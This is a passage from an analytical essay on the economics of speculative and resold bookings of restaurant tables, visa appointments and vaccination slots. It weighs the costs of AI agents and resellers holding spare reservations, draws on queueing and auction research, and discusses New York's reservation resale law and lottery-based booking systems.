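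Speculative bookings would make this worse if they led clinics to overbook more. Suppose some patients' agents hold appointments at three clinics and fail to cancel two. Each clinic then has more no-shows and double-books more slots. The agents' users can still choose whichever appointment works best, while the extra waiting falls on patients the software rates as unreliable. Nobody has reported this happening with AI agents, and it would be harder where each appointment requires a referral.

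### Reservations as insurance, and cancellations that pay

Economists have also found good reasons for customers to book before they are sure. In Png's *Reservations* (1989), customers don't know in advance how much they will value a service, and they would rather avoid risk. The seller has limited capacity and overbooks, so customers also can't be sure of getting a place. A reservation works as insurance, so the seller can charge more. But only the customer learns how much the place is worth to them, so the seller has to design terms that lead customers to reveal it.

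This describes one ordinary restaurant booking quite well. A couple might reserve a table even though one of them could get stuck at work. They get some certainty, and the restaurant gets customers who might otherwise have stayed at home. But in Png's model the seller sets the terms of the insurance and takes its cost into account. When an agent reserves tables at three restaurants, each insures the same dinner without charging for it or knowing about the other two.

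In the earlier example, each restaurant had a 0.6 chance of suiting the user, and a suitable table was worth $30. A second hold therefore adds $7.20 of expected value, but also an average of 0.76 unused tables. On a busy night, an unused table that stays empty costs the restaurant about $115, and another party loses a dinner, also valued at $30. By this rough estimate, the second hold does more harm than good unless the chance of refilling an unused table is above about 93%. On a quiet night, nobody else wants the table, so the second hold may well be worth it.

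Some sellers make money when customers cancel. Xie and Gerstner's *Service Escape* (2007) considers services that customers pay for in advance. If the seller offers a partial refund, a customer who finds something better can cancel. The seller keeps the rest of the payment and sells the place again.

Suppose a hotel sells a room for $100 and refunds $70 on cancellation. If the guest cancels, the hotel keeps $30 and has a chance *r* of reselling the room for $100. If it refused refunds, it would keep the full $100, so it gains from offering the refund when 30 + 100*r* is more than 100, or *r* is above 0.7. It gets an average of $120 when *r* is 0.9 and $90 when *r* is 0.6. Xie and Gerstner also found that offering refunds becomes more profitable, compared with refusing them, when the customer has a better alternative. That makes sense because a customer with a much better alternative will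 accept a smaller refund.

The hotel welcomes a speculative booking on these terms. A restaurant that takes no money in advance has nothing to keep when a customer cancels, so it normally ends up no better off than before the booking. Xie and Gerstner's result might apply to a prepaid tasting menu with a long waiting list, but not to most of the tables an agent can hold for free. Public clinics have even less to gain, since they generally can't charge the second patient more than the first.

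### Sending copies to several queues

Computer scientists have studied *redundant requests*, which look much like the three-table dinner. A program that needs a file can request it from several servers, use the first response and discard the others. A server that is slow for one request may be quick for the next, so sending copies improves the program's chance of reaching a quick one.

Copies also create extra work. *Low Latency via Redundancy* (2013) found that copying requests always makes responses faster when server load is below a certain threshold, as long as copying adds little work for the sender. The paper conjectures that this threshold always lies between 25% and 50% of the servers' capacity. It can't be higher than 50% if every request goes out twice and the servers finish both copies, because servers that were already busy more than half the time would receive more work than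 they could complete.

By that standard, sending copies to a fashionable restaurant on a Friday is a mistake, because nearly all its capacity is in use. A suburban restaurant on a Monday might be below the threshold, but the customer could simply book one table there.

Cancelling the spare copies reduces the extra work, but cancelling can itself take time, so *When Do Redundant Requests Reduce Latency?* (2013) included removal times when working out the best policies. For a restaurant, the equivalent is the delay between the user choosing one table and the other two becoming available.

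In these models, sending copies also harms customers who don't send them. *Reducing Latency via Redundant Requests* (Gardner, Zbarsky and colleagues, 2015) gives exact results for systems in which only some customers send copies, and describes the effects as a "gain" for those customers and "pain" for the rest. Customers who already send copies to every server are not harmed when others start copying. If the same were true of restaurants, diners without agents would lose the most and would have a strong reason to get one.

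The harm depends on the order in which servers take requests. *A Little Redundancy Goes a Long Way* (2019) found that when servers take requests in order of arrival, more copying can make the average wait longer. Servers can instead treat one of each customer's requests as primary and work on spare copies only when no primary request is waiting. *Scheduling for Efficiency and Fairness in Systems with Redundancy* (Gardner, Harchol-Balter and colleagues, 2017) found that under this rule, every group's waiting times improve when some customers start sending copies. The 2019 paper also found that when servers favour customers who send fewer copies, most of the improvement comes from a small amount of copying.

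For restaurants, the primary-request rule would mean that a party's second and third holds give way to anyone without a table. Spare holds would then be nearly harmless. But the restaurant would need to know which holds were spare, and at the moment it often can't tell. Francie, a restaurant in Brooklyn, divides its 85 seats among Resy, OpenTable, SevenRooms and Yelp, none of which connects to the others, so even Francie might have trouble noticing that one person had booked through two of them.

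A cancelled table is also harder to reuse than a server freed by a cancelled request. The server can start on the next request immediately, which moves up everyone in the queue, but a restaurant that loses a 7:30 booking has to find another party that is free at 7:30. Dinner also takes about as long at one restaurant as at another, so duplicate bookings mostly give the user more time to choose rather than a faster meal.

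Waiting lists fit these models better. An agent that joins the lists at five restaurants doesn't keep a table from anyone. If one restaurant calls, the agent can leave the other four lists, and everyone behind the user moves up. If the agent is slow to answer, though, a table may sit empty while the restaurant waits. At Wilde's in Los Angeles, which mainly serves walk-in customers, about 30% of the parties on the waiting list decline when their table is ready.

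### Prompt agents and forgetful people

The best argument for letting agents make speculative bookings is that they don't forget to cancel. Whether this outweighs the extra bookings depends on how many they make and when the user decides which to keep.

Suppose a person books two restaurants, picks one on Friday afternoon, and one time in five forgets to cancel the other. If the restaurant has a 0.6 chance of refilling a cancelled table and no chance of refilling a no-show, the person leaves an average of 0.52 empty tables per dinner. An agent that holds the same two tables and always cancels the spare leaves 0.4, but if it holds three, it leaves 0.8.

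The agent leaves far fewer tables empty if the user decides on Wednesday, when the chance of refilling a cancelled table might be 0.9. With three holds, it then leaves an average of 0.2 tables empty. With seven, the number that made sense for the user in the earlier example, the average rises to 0.6. These figures are invented for a busy night, but they show why cancelling within a second of hearing the user's decision makes little difference if the decision comes at four o'clock on Friday.

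Agents could also cancel ordinary bookings that people would otherwise forget. The benefit would be fairly small for restaurants, because no-shows are already rare. At the Resos rate, 100 ordinary reservations include 2.33 no-shows. If agents cancelled all of these and each table had a 0.6 chance of being refilled, other customers would use about 1.4 more tables. But each surplus hold that an agent makes and then cancels leaves an average of 0.4 tables empty, so four surplus holds would outweigh the gain. With a refill chance of 0.9, it would take about 21. Clinics with much higher no-show rates have more to gain from reliable agents.

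Other people's agents may also raise the chance that a cancelled table is rebooked, because many more people now have an agent to watch booking pages, as Barmann pointed out. A table that comes free at four o'clock might once have stayed empty because nobody looked. Now an agent could take it within seconds for a user who had given up on going out. This would help restaurants a good deal, but it would do less for someone who tried to book by hand on Wednesday, found nothing, and doesn't have an agent to check again on Friday.

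## What happened when restaurant reservations were resold?

Years before AI agents could book dinner for their users, some people held restaurant reservations to sell them. A reseller who can't find a buyer for a reservation has to cancel it or let it become a no-show. These businesses therefore offer some evidence of what happens when people hold many tables they may not need.

### ReservationHop

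Brian Mayer, a San Francisco entrepreneur, launched ReservationHop on 3 July 2014. He had the idea while waiting half an hour for a burrito, according to Young-Saver's *Controversial website puts a price on table reservations* (2014). The company booked tables at popular restaurants far in advance under false names and sold the reservations online. *Entrepreneur* magazine put the price at $8 to $12 a table.

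GeekWire (2014) reported that the company phoned the restaurant to cancel if a reservation was still unsold four hours before the meal. For a 7:30 dinner, that meant 3:30, about when the couple in the earlier example released their spare tables. Richie Nakano, a ramen chef, asked what would happen to unsold reservations. According to The Daily Dot, he told Valleywag that if it were his restaurant, he would check the site every day and delete any bookings he found there.

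Mayer replied that paying for a reservation gives diners "skin in the game", so restaurants might have fewer no-shows. This is plausible for the reservations that sell, but the restaurant also has to refill the tables for those that don't. Suppose it has a 60% chance of refilling a table released four hours ahead, and every paying customer turns up. If 3% of ordinary bookings are no-shows, roughly the American rate that Resos found, ReservationHop would need to sell more than 92% of its reservations to leave fewer tables empty than ordinary diners would.

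The case for resale is better where no-shows are common. Adrian Cummins, head of the Restaurants Association of Ireland, told The Irish Times that about 20% of Irish bookings without deposits were no-shows, and he saw some merit in resale at Christmas. At that rate, selling just over half the tables would be enough. But a restaurant with so many no-shows could also charge a deposit and keep the money.

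ReservationHop didn't last long enough to test this. After a weekend of online abuse, Mayer turned it into a marketplace where diners could sell their own reservations, and then proposed sharing the revenue with restaurants. By 15 July the service was offline. Mayer admitted he had been wrong to assume restaurants wouldn't mind the fake names.

Like ReservationHop, Killer Rezzy in New York resold reservations. It worked with some restaurants as partners, but at others it booked free tables and sold them to diners, according to Fortune (2014).

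### How Appointment Trader works

The best-known reservation marketplace is Appointment Trader, which the entrepreneur Jonas Frey founded in 2021. It began with appointments at motor vehicle offices and soon added restaurants. Unlike ReservationHop, it relies on its users to make the bookings.

A seller can list a reservation they already have, or a diner can post a bid, such as $200 for a table for six at a particular Las Vegas restaurant, and wait for somebody to obtain one. The site then moves the reservation into the buyer's name. Its press release, *New Tradeable Asset Class Launched*, describes an escrow service for these transfers that uses temporary email addresses and phone numbers so that buyer and seller don't have to exchange private details. Frey takes 30% of the price, or 20% if the reservation is prepaid, according to Fox Business' *Restaurateur says 'fighting for our lives'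 against reservation scalping trend*.

Most sales are for $80 to $100, though prices can go much higher. Columbia News Service's *New York Banned Reservation Resales* (2025) reports that Bungalow, an Indian restaurant in New York, had as many as 31 reservations resold in a month, some for as much as $291. In May 2024, the site showed 42 requests for tables at 4 Charles Prime Rib, with bids totaling more than $9,000, or over $200 each.

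The business grew quickly. Robb Report Singapore reported that it had sold $2.4 million worth of reservations by spring 2023, and Columbia News Service put its 2024 sales at about $7 million. Restaurant Business' *Battling the reservation black market* describes the $7 million as the site's revenue, which would mean diners spent $23 million to $35 million. The $7 million was probably total sales, since Columbia News Service used the company's data and described the amount that way. At $80 to $100 a table, that would be roughly 70,000 to 90,000 reservations.

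Some sellers use bots to get tables. Amy Zhou, who runs operations for the company behind the steakhouse COTE, said that people program them to detect when a restaurant releases its tables and immediately take every one. Other sellers rely on connections. The site's top seller made $365,000 in 2024, which Frey attributed to relationships with restaurants rather than hundreds of bookings. He described how someone in Las Vegas might tip a restaurant's manager to get a table that a buyer had already requested.

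This difference matters to the restaurant because a seller who finds a buyer before booking has a definite customer for the table. The booking isn't speculative, and no table is left empty for lack of a buyer, though the sale may still be unfair to people who can't pay. A seller who books 20 tables and then looks for buyers is booking speculatively, as ReservationHop did.

Appointment Trader has a rule to limit the second kind of selling. If someone uploads more than ten reservations and sells fewer than half, the account goes into a warning state and can't add more. If they sell fewer than a quarter, the site bans the account. Frey argued that this rule keeps the platform from causing no-shows.

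Without such a rule, a seller would have little reason to stop. A $90 sale leaves the seller $63 after a 30% commission. If booking, listing and cancelling a table takes $2 worth of effort, the seller comes out ahead on average even when a table has only a one in 30 chance of selling. The site's limit is much stricter, but it still allows a lot of waste. A seller who lists 20 tables and sells ten is in good standing, and if the restaurants refill 60% of the other ten, four stay empty.

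As Frey described it, the limit also counts sales, not whether the restaurant gets unsold tables back in time to refill them. A seller who cancels every unsold table a week ahead gets the same score as one who never cancels. Frey said most buyers want a table for the same day or the next, so sellers are unlikely to cancel a week ahead and lose most of their chance of a sale. Unsold tables therefore tend to come back late, when they are hardest to refill.

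### What happened to unsold tables

Resy found that between October 2023 and April 2024, "presumed bots and brokers" had four times the no-show rate of its other users and cancelled late twice as often. This is probably the best available evidence that speculative holding leaves tables empty, but it depends on how Resy identified the resellers. If Resy counted missed bookings as a sign of reselling, the comparison is partly circular.

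Zhou told Fox Business that her restaurants usually had no-show rates of 5% to 10%, but that in 2023 the rate rose to 25% "seemingly overnight". The staff also noticed the same name on many bookings, with different people arriving each time.

Resy's ratio gives a rough check on this. If ordinary diners at Zhou's restaurants missed 10% of their bookings and resellers missed four times that share, or 40%, resellers would have to hold half the reservations for the overall rate to reach 25%. If ordinary diners missed 5%, resellers would miss 20%, and the overall rate could not reach 25% even if resellers held every reservation. So either resellers held a very large share of the reservations, or they missed them more often at Zhou's restaurants than elsewhere on Resy, or something else contributed.

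No-show fees should have discouraged this, but many of the bots used invalid card details, according to Zhou, so the restaurants couldn't collect. Commander's Palace, a popular restaurant in New Orleans, doesn't charge a cancellation fee. Its operations manager, Steve Woodruff, believes resellers leave unsold tables unused, and then he has to scramble to fill them.

When a table sits empty, the servers lose their tips even if the restaurant collects a fee. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the state's law on resale, made this point in an interview with the law firm Holland & Knight, *New York State Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act Cracks Down* (2025). The earlier estimate of $115 for an empty table leaves out these lost tips.

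These losses fell on a small number of restaurants. Resy's chief executive, Pablo Rivero, said resale affected less than 2% of the restaurants on its platform. In a survey by the National Restaurant Association, almost 15% of diners at full-service restaurants said a third-party website had charged them for a reservation. The two figures are hard to reconcile, and some of those diners may have been thinking of ordinary deposits. The association was also campaigning for laws against resale at the time.

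### Who gains when tables have a price?

Giorgio Castiglia of the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, defended the resellers in a July 2024 essay for Econlib. He argued that when a restaurant gives tables to whoever books first, someone who decides on Thursday to go out on Friday has no chance, however much the dinner matters to them. Resale lets that person buy the table from someone who cares less. Matthew Feeney of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had made a similar case for ReservationHop, using the example of a diner who wants to propose marriage.

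Castiglia also argued that a wait of several months shows that a restaurant charges too little. It could raise its menu prices or charge for the table, and because it does neither, the reseller collects the difference. He suggested that a restaurant might accept this because it values the fame that comes with a long waiting list, or the certainty of a full dining room months ahead. He conceded that restaurants may lose customers when reservations listed for resale don't sell.

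Restaurateurs tend to see the low price as their own choice and think resellers undermine it. Vikas Khanna, the chef at Bungalow, said that the restaurant keeps its menu prices reasonable for a reason and that he would never let Appointment Trader sell its tables. Bungalow's reservationist took calls from people asking why tables unavailable on Resy were for sale elsewhere. Restaurants also want to know who is coming. Bores said that some try to keep out customers who have behaved badly before, which is difficult when the booking is in someone else's name.

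Some of the disagreement is about what "value" means. A diner who pays $500 for a table may want it more than anyone else, or may just be rich. Frey answered that the rich already get in through clubs and connections, and that his site gives outsiders a way to compete. Bores thought it fairer to set an alarm for nine o'clock on the day the tables are released, since anyone can do that. His argument is weaker now than it was in 2025 because agents compete for the same tables.

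Economists have measured the two sides of this trade for concert tickets. In *Resale and Rent-Seeking*, Leslie and Sorensen (2014) combined records of original sales and resales for major rock concerts. They estimated a model in which fans and brokers decide whether to buy at the original sale based partly on the expected resale price. If a ticket is cheap at first and expensive later, more people will hurry to buy it, including brokers who don't want to see the concert. Economists call this *rent-seeking*, effort to capture something valuable rather than produce it.

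Leslie and Sorensen estimated that resale increased the total value audiences got from tickets by 5% on average, because tickets moved to people who valued them more. But extra rent-seeking cancelled out a third of that gain, leaving a little over 3%. Their earlier working paper, *The Welfare Effects of Ticket Resale*, had estimated that rent-seeking cancelled out half of the gain.

This result doesn't easily carry over to restaurants. A broker who can't sell a concert ticket loses the money they paid for it, and the band has already been paid. A reseller who can't sell a free reservation loses almost nothing, but the restaurant loses a customer. Woodruff pointed out the same difference. We therefore expect resellers to hold more unsold reservations than brokers hold unsold tickets, and the study's 5% doesn't include the business restaurants would lose as a result.

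The figures from the previous section help show how much this matters. Suppose a buyer pays $90 for a table that would otherwise have gone to a diner who valued it at $30. The payment only transfers money, but the table goes to someone who values it at least $60 more. If rent-seeking uses up a third of that gain, as with concerts, $40 is left. By contrast, a table that stays empty costs the restaurant about $115 and a diner $30, or about $145 in total.

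A seller who sells half the tables leaves one unsold for each sale. The resale then does more good than harm only if the $40 gain is larger than $145 multiplied by the chance that the unsold table stays empty, which requires a refill chance above about 72%. With a refill chance of 60%, the expected loss is $58, which is more than the gain. If the seller doesn't cancel and nobody refills the table, the loss is the full $145. A seller who sells nine tables out of ten leaves only one unsold for every nine sales, so even a no-show costs just $16 per sale.

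The economic case for resale depends heavily on how many tables sellers hold for each one they sell, and on when they release the rest. The case for an agent holding spare tables for its own user depends on the same two things, but its holds don't move a table to anyone who values it more.

The lawyer Charles Weiss compared selling a reservation to selling a place in a queue. If nobody buys the place, the seller leaves and the next person moves up, so nobody loses anything. In Bores's version, the reseller arrives early, writes his own name in chalk on the first, third and fifth spots, and tells everyone else that those are taken.

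### New York's law

New York was the first state to act against reservation resale. Governor Kathy Hochul's office called the trade a "predatory black market" when it announced on 19 December 2024 that she had signed the Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act (Spectrum News 13, 2024). The law took effect on 17 February 2025.

The law applies to any "third-party restaurant reservation service". The New York State Senate's *Unauthorized restaurant reservations* (2025) defines this as a website, app or other internet service that "offers or arranges for reserving" a table for a customer and doesn't belong to the restaurant's owner. The definition excludes any service with a contract to distribute the restaurant's reservations, either with the restaurant or with a company that the restaurant gave the distribution rights to. Resy and OpenTable can therefore keep operating.

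A service that the law covers may not "list, advertise, promote, or sell" a restaurant's reservations on its platform without a written agreement with the restaurant. A violation carries a penalty of up to $1,000 per restaurant per day. A site that listed ten restaurants for 30 days without permission could face up to $300,000 in penalties.

The Act is narrower than news reports sometimes suggest. It doesn't mention bots, and Weiss (2025) pointed out in *New York Curbs Scalping of Restaurant Reservations* that it doesn't ban resale as such. The ban applies to websites and apps, so someone who sells a reservation to a colleague in person seems to be outside it. A restaurant can also charge for its own tables or let a marketplace sell them.

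Diners and restaurants have no right under the Act to sue. Bores had wanted one, but he dropped it so that the bill would pass before the legislature's session ended in June. The version that passed in 2024 included a sentence about proceedings before a state agency to recover penalties or restitution. New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S777* (2025) removed that sentence. According to BillTrack50's *NY A00843* (2025), the governor signed the change on 14 February 2025, three days before the Act took effect. The remaining text doesn't name anyone to enforce the Act. In the Holland & Knight interview, Christopher Riano, another of the firm's lawyers, took enforcement to be the attorney general's job.

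As of May 2025, the law seemed to be working without enforcement. When Weiss asked whether the attorney general had sent warnings or brought cases, Bores named none and pointed out that the resale apps no longer offered tables in New York. Appointment Trader had stopped doing so in February.

Frey soon planned to return. In July 2025, Columbia News Service described a new version of the site, in which users make requests to an AI chatbot. In New York, a diner would describe the table they wanted in a text box, and the site would put them in touch with a "concierge", another user who could get it. Frey argued that the site itself would not list or sell anything. He also relied on Section 230, a federal law that largely protects websites from liability for what their users post.

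Lawyers who spoke to Columbia News Service were doubtful. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics said a court would ask whether the case was about speech, which Section 230 protects, or conduct, such as helping to sell a table. Taking a commission on each sale looks more like conduct. Frey admitted that the only way to find out was to try, but he was still watching how the new version did elsewhere before opening it in New York.

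It is hard to tell how much the Act helped restaurants. Rivero reported that no-shows by bots had fallen by half, but he credited a Resy task force that began work in 2024, before the law. Resy had also stopped users from adding the same credit card to several accounts. Nobody seems to have published counts of empty tables in New York from before and after February 2025.

Diners who could pay also found other ways to get tables. Dorsia, a members' club that gets tables directly from restaurants, grew by 35% after the law took effect. Its members commit to spending a minimum amount, which at The Corner Store in Manhattan is at least $250 a person on some days. The restaurant gets the money, and a diner who has committed $250 is unlikely to miss the reservation.

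By June 2025, Florida, Hawaii and Nevada had followed New York with similar laws, bills in Louisiana and Illinois were waiting for their governors' signatures, and California and New Jersey were still considering theirs, according to the National Restaurant Association's *3rd party reservations unappetizing to restaurants and customers* (2025). The Independent Restaurant Coalition had also worked with Congress on a federal bill in 2024.

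### Would these laws stop an agent that books for its own user?

Jackson raised this question about New York in October 2026. One of his cases was the investor Resy banned, whose agent had looked for a table at 4 Charles Prime Rib "hundreds of times every hour of the day".

Muse probably fits the definition of a reservation service because it is an internet service, Meta doesn't own the restaurants, and Muse arranges a reservation for a customer when it books a table through a browser. ChatGPT may fall outside the definition when it books through Resy, because Resy gets its distribution rights from the restaurant and could pass them on by contract.

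However, an agent can fit the definition without breaking the ban. The definition includes "arranges", but the ban covers only listing, advertising, promoting and selling. An agent that opens a restaurant's website and books a table in its user's name doesn't obviously do any of these. The user may pay $20 a month for the agent, but that pays for a general assistant, not for a table. On this reading, the Act doesn't apply to the Friday couple's agent, whether it books one table or three.

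The bill's formal title gives some support to the opposite reading. It says the bill prohibits services from "arranging unauthorized restaurant reservations", and Spectrum News 13 summarised the bill in much the same way. A court might use the title to interpret an unclear passage, but the list of four banned acts is fairly clear, so this argument seems weaker. An AI company would take a bigger risk if it advertised tables at particular restaurants without an agreement with them, since that could count as promoting their reservations. It would also face legal trouble if it charged $50 for each table its agent obtained.

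The federal law on ticket bots, the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016, takes a different approach. It bans getting around the technical measures that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits or keep their queues in order. It also bans selling tickets obtained this way if the seller took part or should have known. Britain banned the use of bots to beat ticket limits in 2017, and the European Union followed in 2022, according to Pearson's *Examples of rent seeking in economic theory*.

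The BOTS Act can therefore apply to someone who never resells anything. A fan who uses software to get past a four-ticket limit breaks the rule even if all the tickets are for friends. New York's Act regulates only the platforms that offer tables and has no such rule about how people obtain them.

The BOTS Act covers only tickets to public events such as concerts, plays and sports, in venues that hold more than 200 people. An ordinary dinner reservation isn't a ticket to an event. Some restaurants, such as Alinea in Chicago, sell tickets for dinner, but few of them have more than 200 seats.

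Even if Congress extended the BOTS Act to restaurants, the law would catch only some surplus holds. Suppose Resy allowed each person one table per evening and enforced this by checking phone numbers. The law would catch an agent that used a second phone number to book another table, but not one that spread the three Friday tables across different platforms, because that agent would have stayed within each platform's limit.

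Other laws can apply when someone books under a false identity. In a case that did not involve resale, the U.S. Department of Justice accused a man of using fake names, email addresses and phone numbers to make over 300 reservations at Chicago restaurants, for about 1,200 seats. An agent that holds three tables under its user's real name and cancels two of them makes far fewer bookings and uses no false identity.

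## What happened when software could book free public appointments?

A public office usually can't respond to resellers by charging for appointments and keeping the money, as a restaurant can with its tables, because it offers appointments free so that people can get a visa or a passport whatever their income. When more people want appointments than the office can see, a free appointment becomes worth money to whoever books it first.

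In 2014, many Syrian refugees in Beirut wanted German visas so that they could study or join their families. The German consulate offered free interview appointments on a website, first come, first served. New appointments disappeared almost immediately, and resellers charged up to $500 for one at the consulates in Beirut, Tehran and Shanghai. Yet many people with bookings never turned up. The German Foreign Office asked a group of economists for advice. *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems* (Hakimov, Heller and colleagues, 2019) explained how the trade works and proposed a lottery to end it.

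### Cancelling for a customer

The booking system required identity details, so resellers couldn't just hand an appointment to a buyer. Instead, they booked under invented names. Once a customer paid, the reseller's software cancelled the fake booking and rebooked the slot in the customer's name. Someone else could in principle have taken the slot in between, but the switch took only a fraction of a second. If no customer came forward, the reseller sometimes didn't cancel, which helps explain the no-shows.

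The Foreign Office tried waiting before it put cancelled appointments back online. However, it has to release each appointment eventually or waste it, and the software is still the first to detect the release. It also added appointments, brought in private firms and gave out some appointments by email, but resellers were still active in 2019.

German visa appointments have stayed hard to get in some places. The Migration Policy Centre describes a later study of more than 50 booking attempts over ten months, which found success rates from almost zero to 100%. Those figures don't show how much of the difficulty came from resellers and how much from a shortage of staff.

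### Why the reseller books everything

Hakimov and colleagues built a simple model of this market. Each person wants one appointment and knows privately what it is worth to them. One reseller, who has no use for an appointment, decides whether to pay a fixed cost to enter the market. If he enters, he sets a single price, and each person either buys from him or applies to the office directly. He can invent as many names as he likes, and the office can't tell them from real ones.

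Under first-come, first-served booking, the reseller takes every appointment, including those he has no buyer for. Holding the extras costs him nothing and leaves none for people who apply directly. Everyone who values an appointment above his price therefore buys one from him.

Suppose five people want four appointments, and each values an appointment at 50 to 100 points. The reseller pays 150 points to enter the market. At a price of 60, each person is 80% likely to be willing to buy, so the reseller would sell 3.67 appointments on average and make a profit of about 70 points. A higher price would bring in more per sale but leave more appointments unsold.

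The reseller can also create a shortage himself. If only three people want the four appointments, he can book all four and make the three pay. At these numbers he would only break even, but with lower costs he would profit.

A refundable deposit would not necessarily keep resellers out. In the online appendix to the published article, Hakimov and colleagues worked through a case with 15 appointments and 20 people, who value an appointment at between 10 and 100 points. The deposit is 2 points, which the reseller loses each time he rebooks a slot for a customer. He still enters, charges 28 points, sells about 14 of the 15 appointments and expects a profit of 259 points. The deposit does stop him from holding appointments without buyers, so in the model it drives him out when there are enough appointments for everyone. This is less reassuring if the reseller can book first and look for customers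 later, as resellers often do.

### Booking by lottery

Hakimov and colleagues proposed a *batch* system instead. The office collects applications for a set period, such as a day, and accepts one per identity. In the evening it gives out the open appointments. If there are too few, it draws the winners at random. A cancelled appointment goes into the next day's draw.

Speed no longer helps, because an application at one minute past nine has the same chance as one at four in the afternoon. The reseller also can't transfer an appointment booked under an invented name to a customer, because once he cancels it, the slot goes into a draw among all applicants. He can still enter a customer's real name, but the customer could do that for free with the same chance of winning, so nobody has a reason to pay him.

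Both parts of the design are necessary. If the office ended the transfers but kept first-come booking, people would give the reseller their details in advance and pay for his speed. If it held a lottery but didn't check identities, he could enter thousands of invented names, win nearly all the appointments and sell them. The American Economic Association's *Black market for appointments* (2021) therefore notes that the system is unlikely to suit big concerts, where checking everyone's identity at the door is too much trouble.

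Even with identity checks at the appointment, the reseller could flood the draw with invented applicants to punish people for not buying. He would win appointments he couldn't sell, and they would go to waste. In one version of the model, a few people pay him because of this threat. But his expected revenue can't exceed about 55% of the highest value anyone places on a single appointment, so he would rarely cover his costs. Invented applicants would be a bigger problem if somebody wanted to sabotage the office rather than make money.

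### The laboratory test

To test the model, Hakimov and colleagues recruited 240 people at the Technical University of Berlin and divided them into 40 groups of six. One person in each group played the reseller and the others played people seeking appointments. Each round had four appointments. Five people wanted one in half of the rounds, and only three did in the other half. The values and costs were the same as in the five-person example above, and each point was worth two cents.

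Each group played 40 rounds. The booking system and the number of seekers stayed the same for five rounds at a time, and every group went through all four combinations twice. The results from the second time, when the players had some experience, were:

| Booking system | Seekers for four appointments | Resellers who entered | Average reseller profit | Average seeker payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
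| First come, first served | 5 | 79% | 23 | 37 |
| First come, first served | 3 | 47% | −20 | 55 |
| Lottery | 5 | 20.5% | −23 | 69 |
| Lottery | 3 | 7.5% | −10 | 74 |

The payoffs for five seekers account for one of them going without an appointment. Resellers made money only when booking was first-come and there was a shortage, as the model predicts. They quickly learned to stay out of the lottery. In lottery rounds with five seekers, 29 of the 40 resellers entered the first round, but only six entered the last.

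Resellers earned much less than the 70 points the model predicts for a shortage, partly because seekers turned down about a quarter of the offers that would have left them better off. Hakimov and colleagues think the seekers may have been trying to discourage the reseller. A refugee who needs a visa to join their family is probably less willing to refuse such an offer than a volunteer playing for a few euros.

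When appointments were scarce, the lottery and first-come booking both filled around 90% of them. Under first-come booking, some seekers refused to pay and the reseller's spare appointments went unused. Under the lottery, a few resellers still entered and flooded the draw. But the lottery nearly doubled seekers' payoffs. With only three seekers, it also reduced waste, leaving about 5% of the appointments people needed unfilled, compared with 15–20% under first-come booking.

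The experiment also gives only weak support to the argument that resale moves places to people who value them more. The five seekers can be ranked from one, for the person who values an appointment most, to five. In rounds where all four appointments found a user, the winners' average rank was 2.88 under first-come booking and 3.01 under the lottery. A perfect allocation would give 2.5 and a random one 3, so the reseller achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement over random allocation.

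### Would a lottery stop agents that don't resell?

An AI agent that books for its own user doesn't need fake names or a buyer. Under first-come booking, its user still gets speed, which is much of what the reseller's customers pay for. A lottery removes that advantage whether or not anyone resells, so this half of the result should hold for agents.

The other half is less secure because the model assumes that every person is certain to want one appointment and that they all apply to the same office. An agent can enter its user in several lotteries at once. Hakimov, Kübler and colleagues warned of this problem during the COVID-19 pandemic in *Appointments for vaccinations*. If hospitals keep separate lists, people may join more than one to improve their chances, win two appointments and turn up for only one.

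Suppose two hospitals have 25 appointments each and 100 people want one. If 50 people apply to each hospital, everyone has a 50% chance and no appointment is wasted. Someone who secretly applies to both raises their chance to about 75%, so the temptation is strong. But if all 100 apply to both, each person's chance at either hospital falls to 25%. On average, about 44 people win at least one appointment, and six of them win two. Everyone has made twice as many applications, and about six fewer people have an appointment than if each had applied once, split evenly between the hospitals.

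A good agent would undo most of this damage by cancelling the spare appointment the same evening, in time for the next draw. As with restaurant tables, cancelling helps much less if the agent holds both appointments until the user decides.

A single lottery doesn't stop people from applying before they know whether they need an appointment. Suppose there are 60 appointments for two groups of 60 people. Everyone in the first group definitely needs one, and each person in the second has a one in three chance of needing one. When applying takes effort, many people in the second group won't apply. If agents apply for everyone, about 30 appointments go to the second group, and about 20 of these turn out to be unnecessary, while about 30 people in the first group don't get one.

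People already do this without agents when the wait is long enough. Hakimov and colleagues mention Stockholm's waiting list for rental apartments, where the wait had reached 20 years and parents were registering newborn babies. A baby on the list doesn't keep an apartment empty, but at 20 they will be ahead of somebody who moved to the city the year before and urgently needs a home.

### Vaccination appointments

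The first vaccination appointments of 2021 were free, far too few and possibly a matter of life and death, which gave people every reason to hoard them except profit. In Germany, people aged 80 and over were getting up early to try a website or spending hours on hold. Those with children or grandchildren who could redial several times a minute had a much better chance than those with nobody to help. Anyone with an AI agent could now get that kind of help, though people over 80 may be among the last to have one.

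In these conditions, it is natural to apply to every hospital in reach. A frightened person doesn't know which hospital will offer an appointment, and each additional application takes only time. No reseller is involved, and the person may intend to cancel the spares. Hakimov and colleagues warned about double bookings but did not count them, so we can't learn from their article how many people did this or how many doses it wasted.

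The waste also depended on how readily clinics gave spare doses to other people. When a vaccine freezer failed in Seattle, hospital staff quickly vaccinated as many people as they could, regardless of priority group. A clinic that can do this has a refill chance close to one, but the chance is lower if the clinic has to find another person over 80 before closing time.

Some governments avoided the race for appointments by keeping one list. British Columbia asked residents to register once and invited them to book as they became eligible and supplies arrived. Singapore also collected names first and later texted people booking links. *No Screening is More Efficient with Multiple Objects* (2024) cites one account of the Singapore system that credits separating registration from booking with preventing surges on the booking site.

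People invited at the same time could still race each other for the best appointments. But if the government invites 500 people for about 500 appointments, a fast agent can get its user a better hour while hardly affecting who gets vaccinated. A single list also makes it easier to spot people who register twice. The government has to choose the number of invitations carefully, since some people won't respond. Hakimov and colleagues similarly pointed out that sending out too few booking codes in Germany would leave vaccine unused, while sending out too many would make people race for appointments again.

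### British driving tests

The best-documented case of software booking public appointments is probably the British driving test. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs the tests, releases most places at 6am on Mondays, up to 24 weeks ahead. The test isn't free, but the weekday fee is only £62, and some learners have paid resellers up to £500, according to *Investigation into car driving test waiting times* (2025) by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog.

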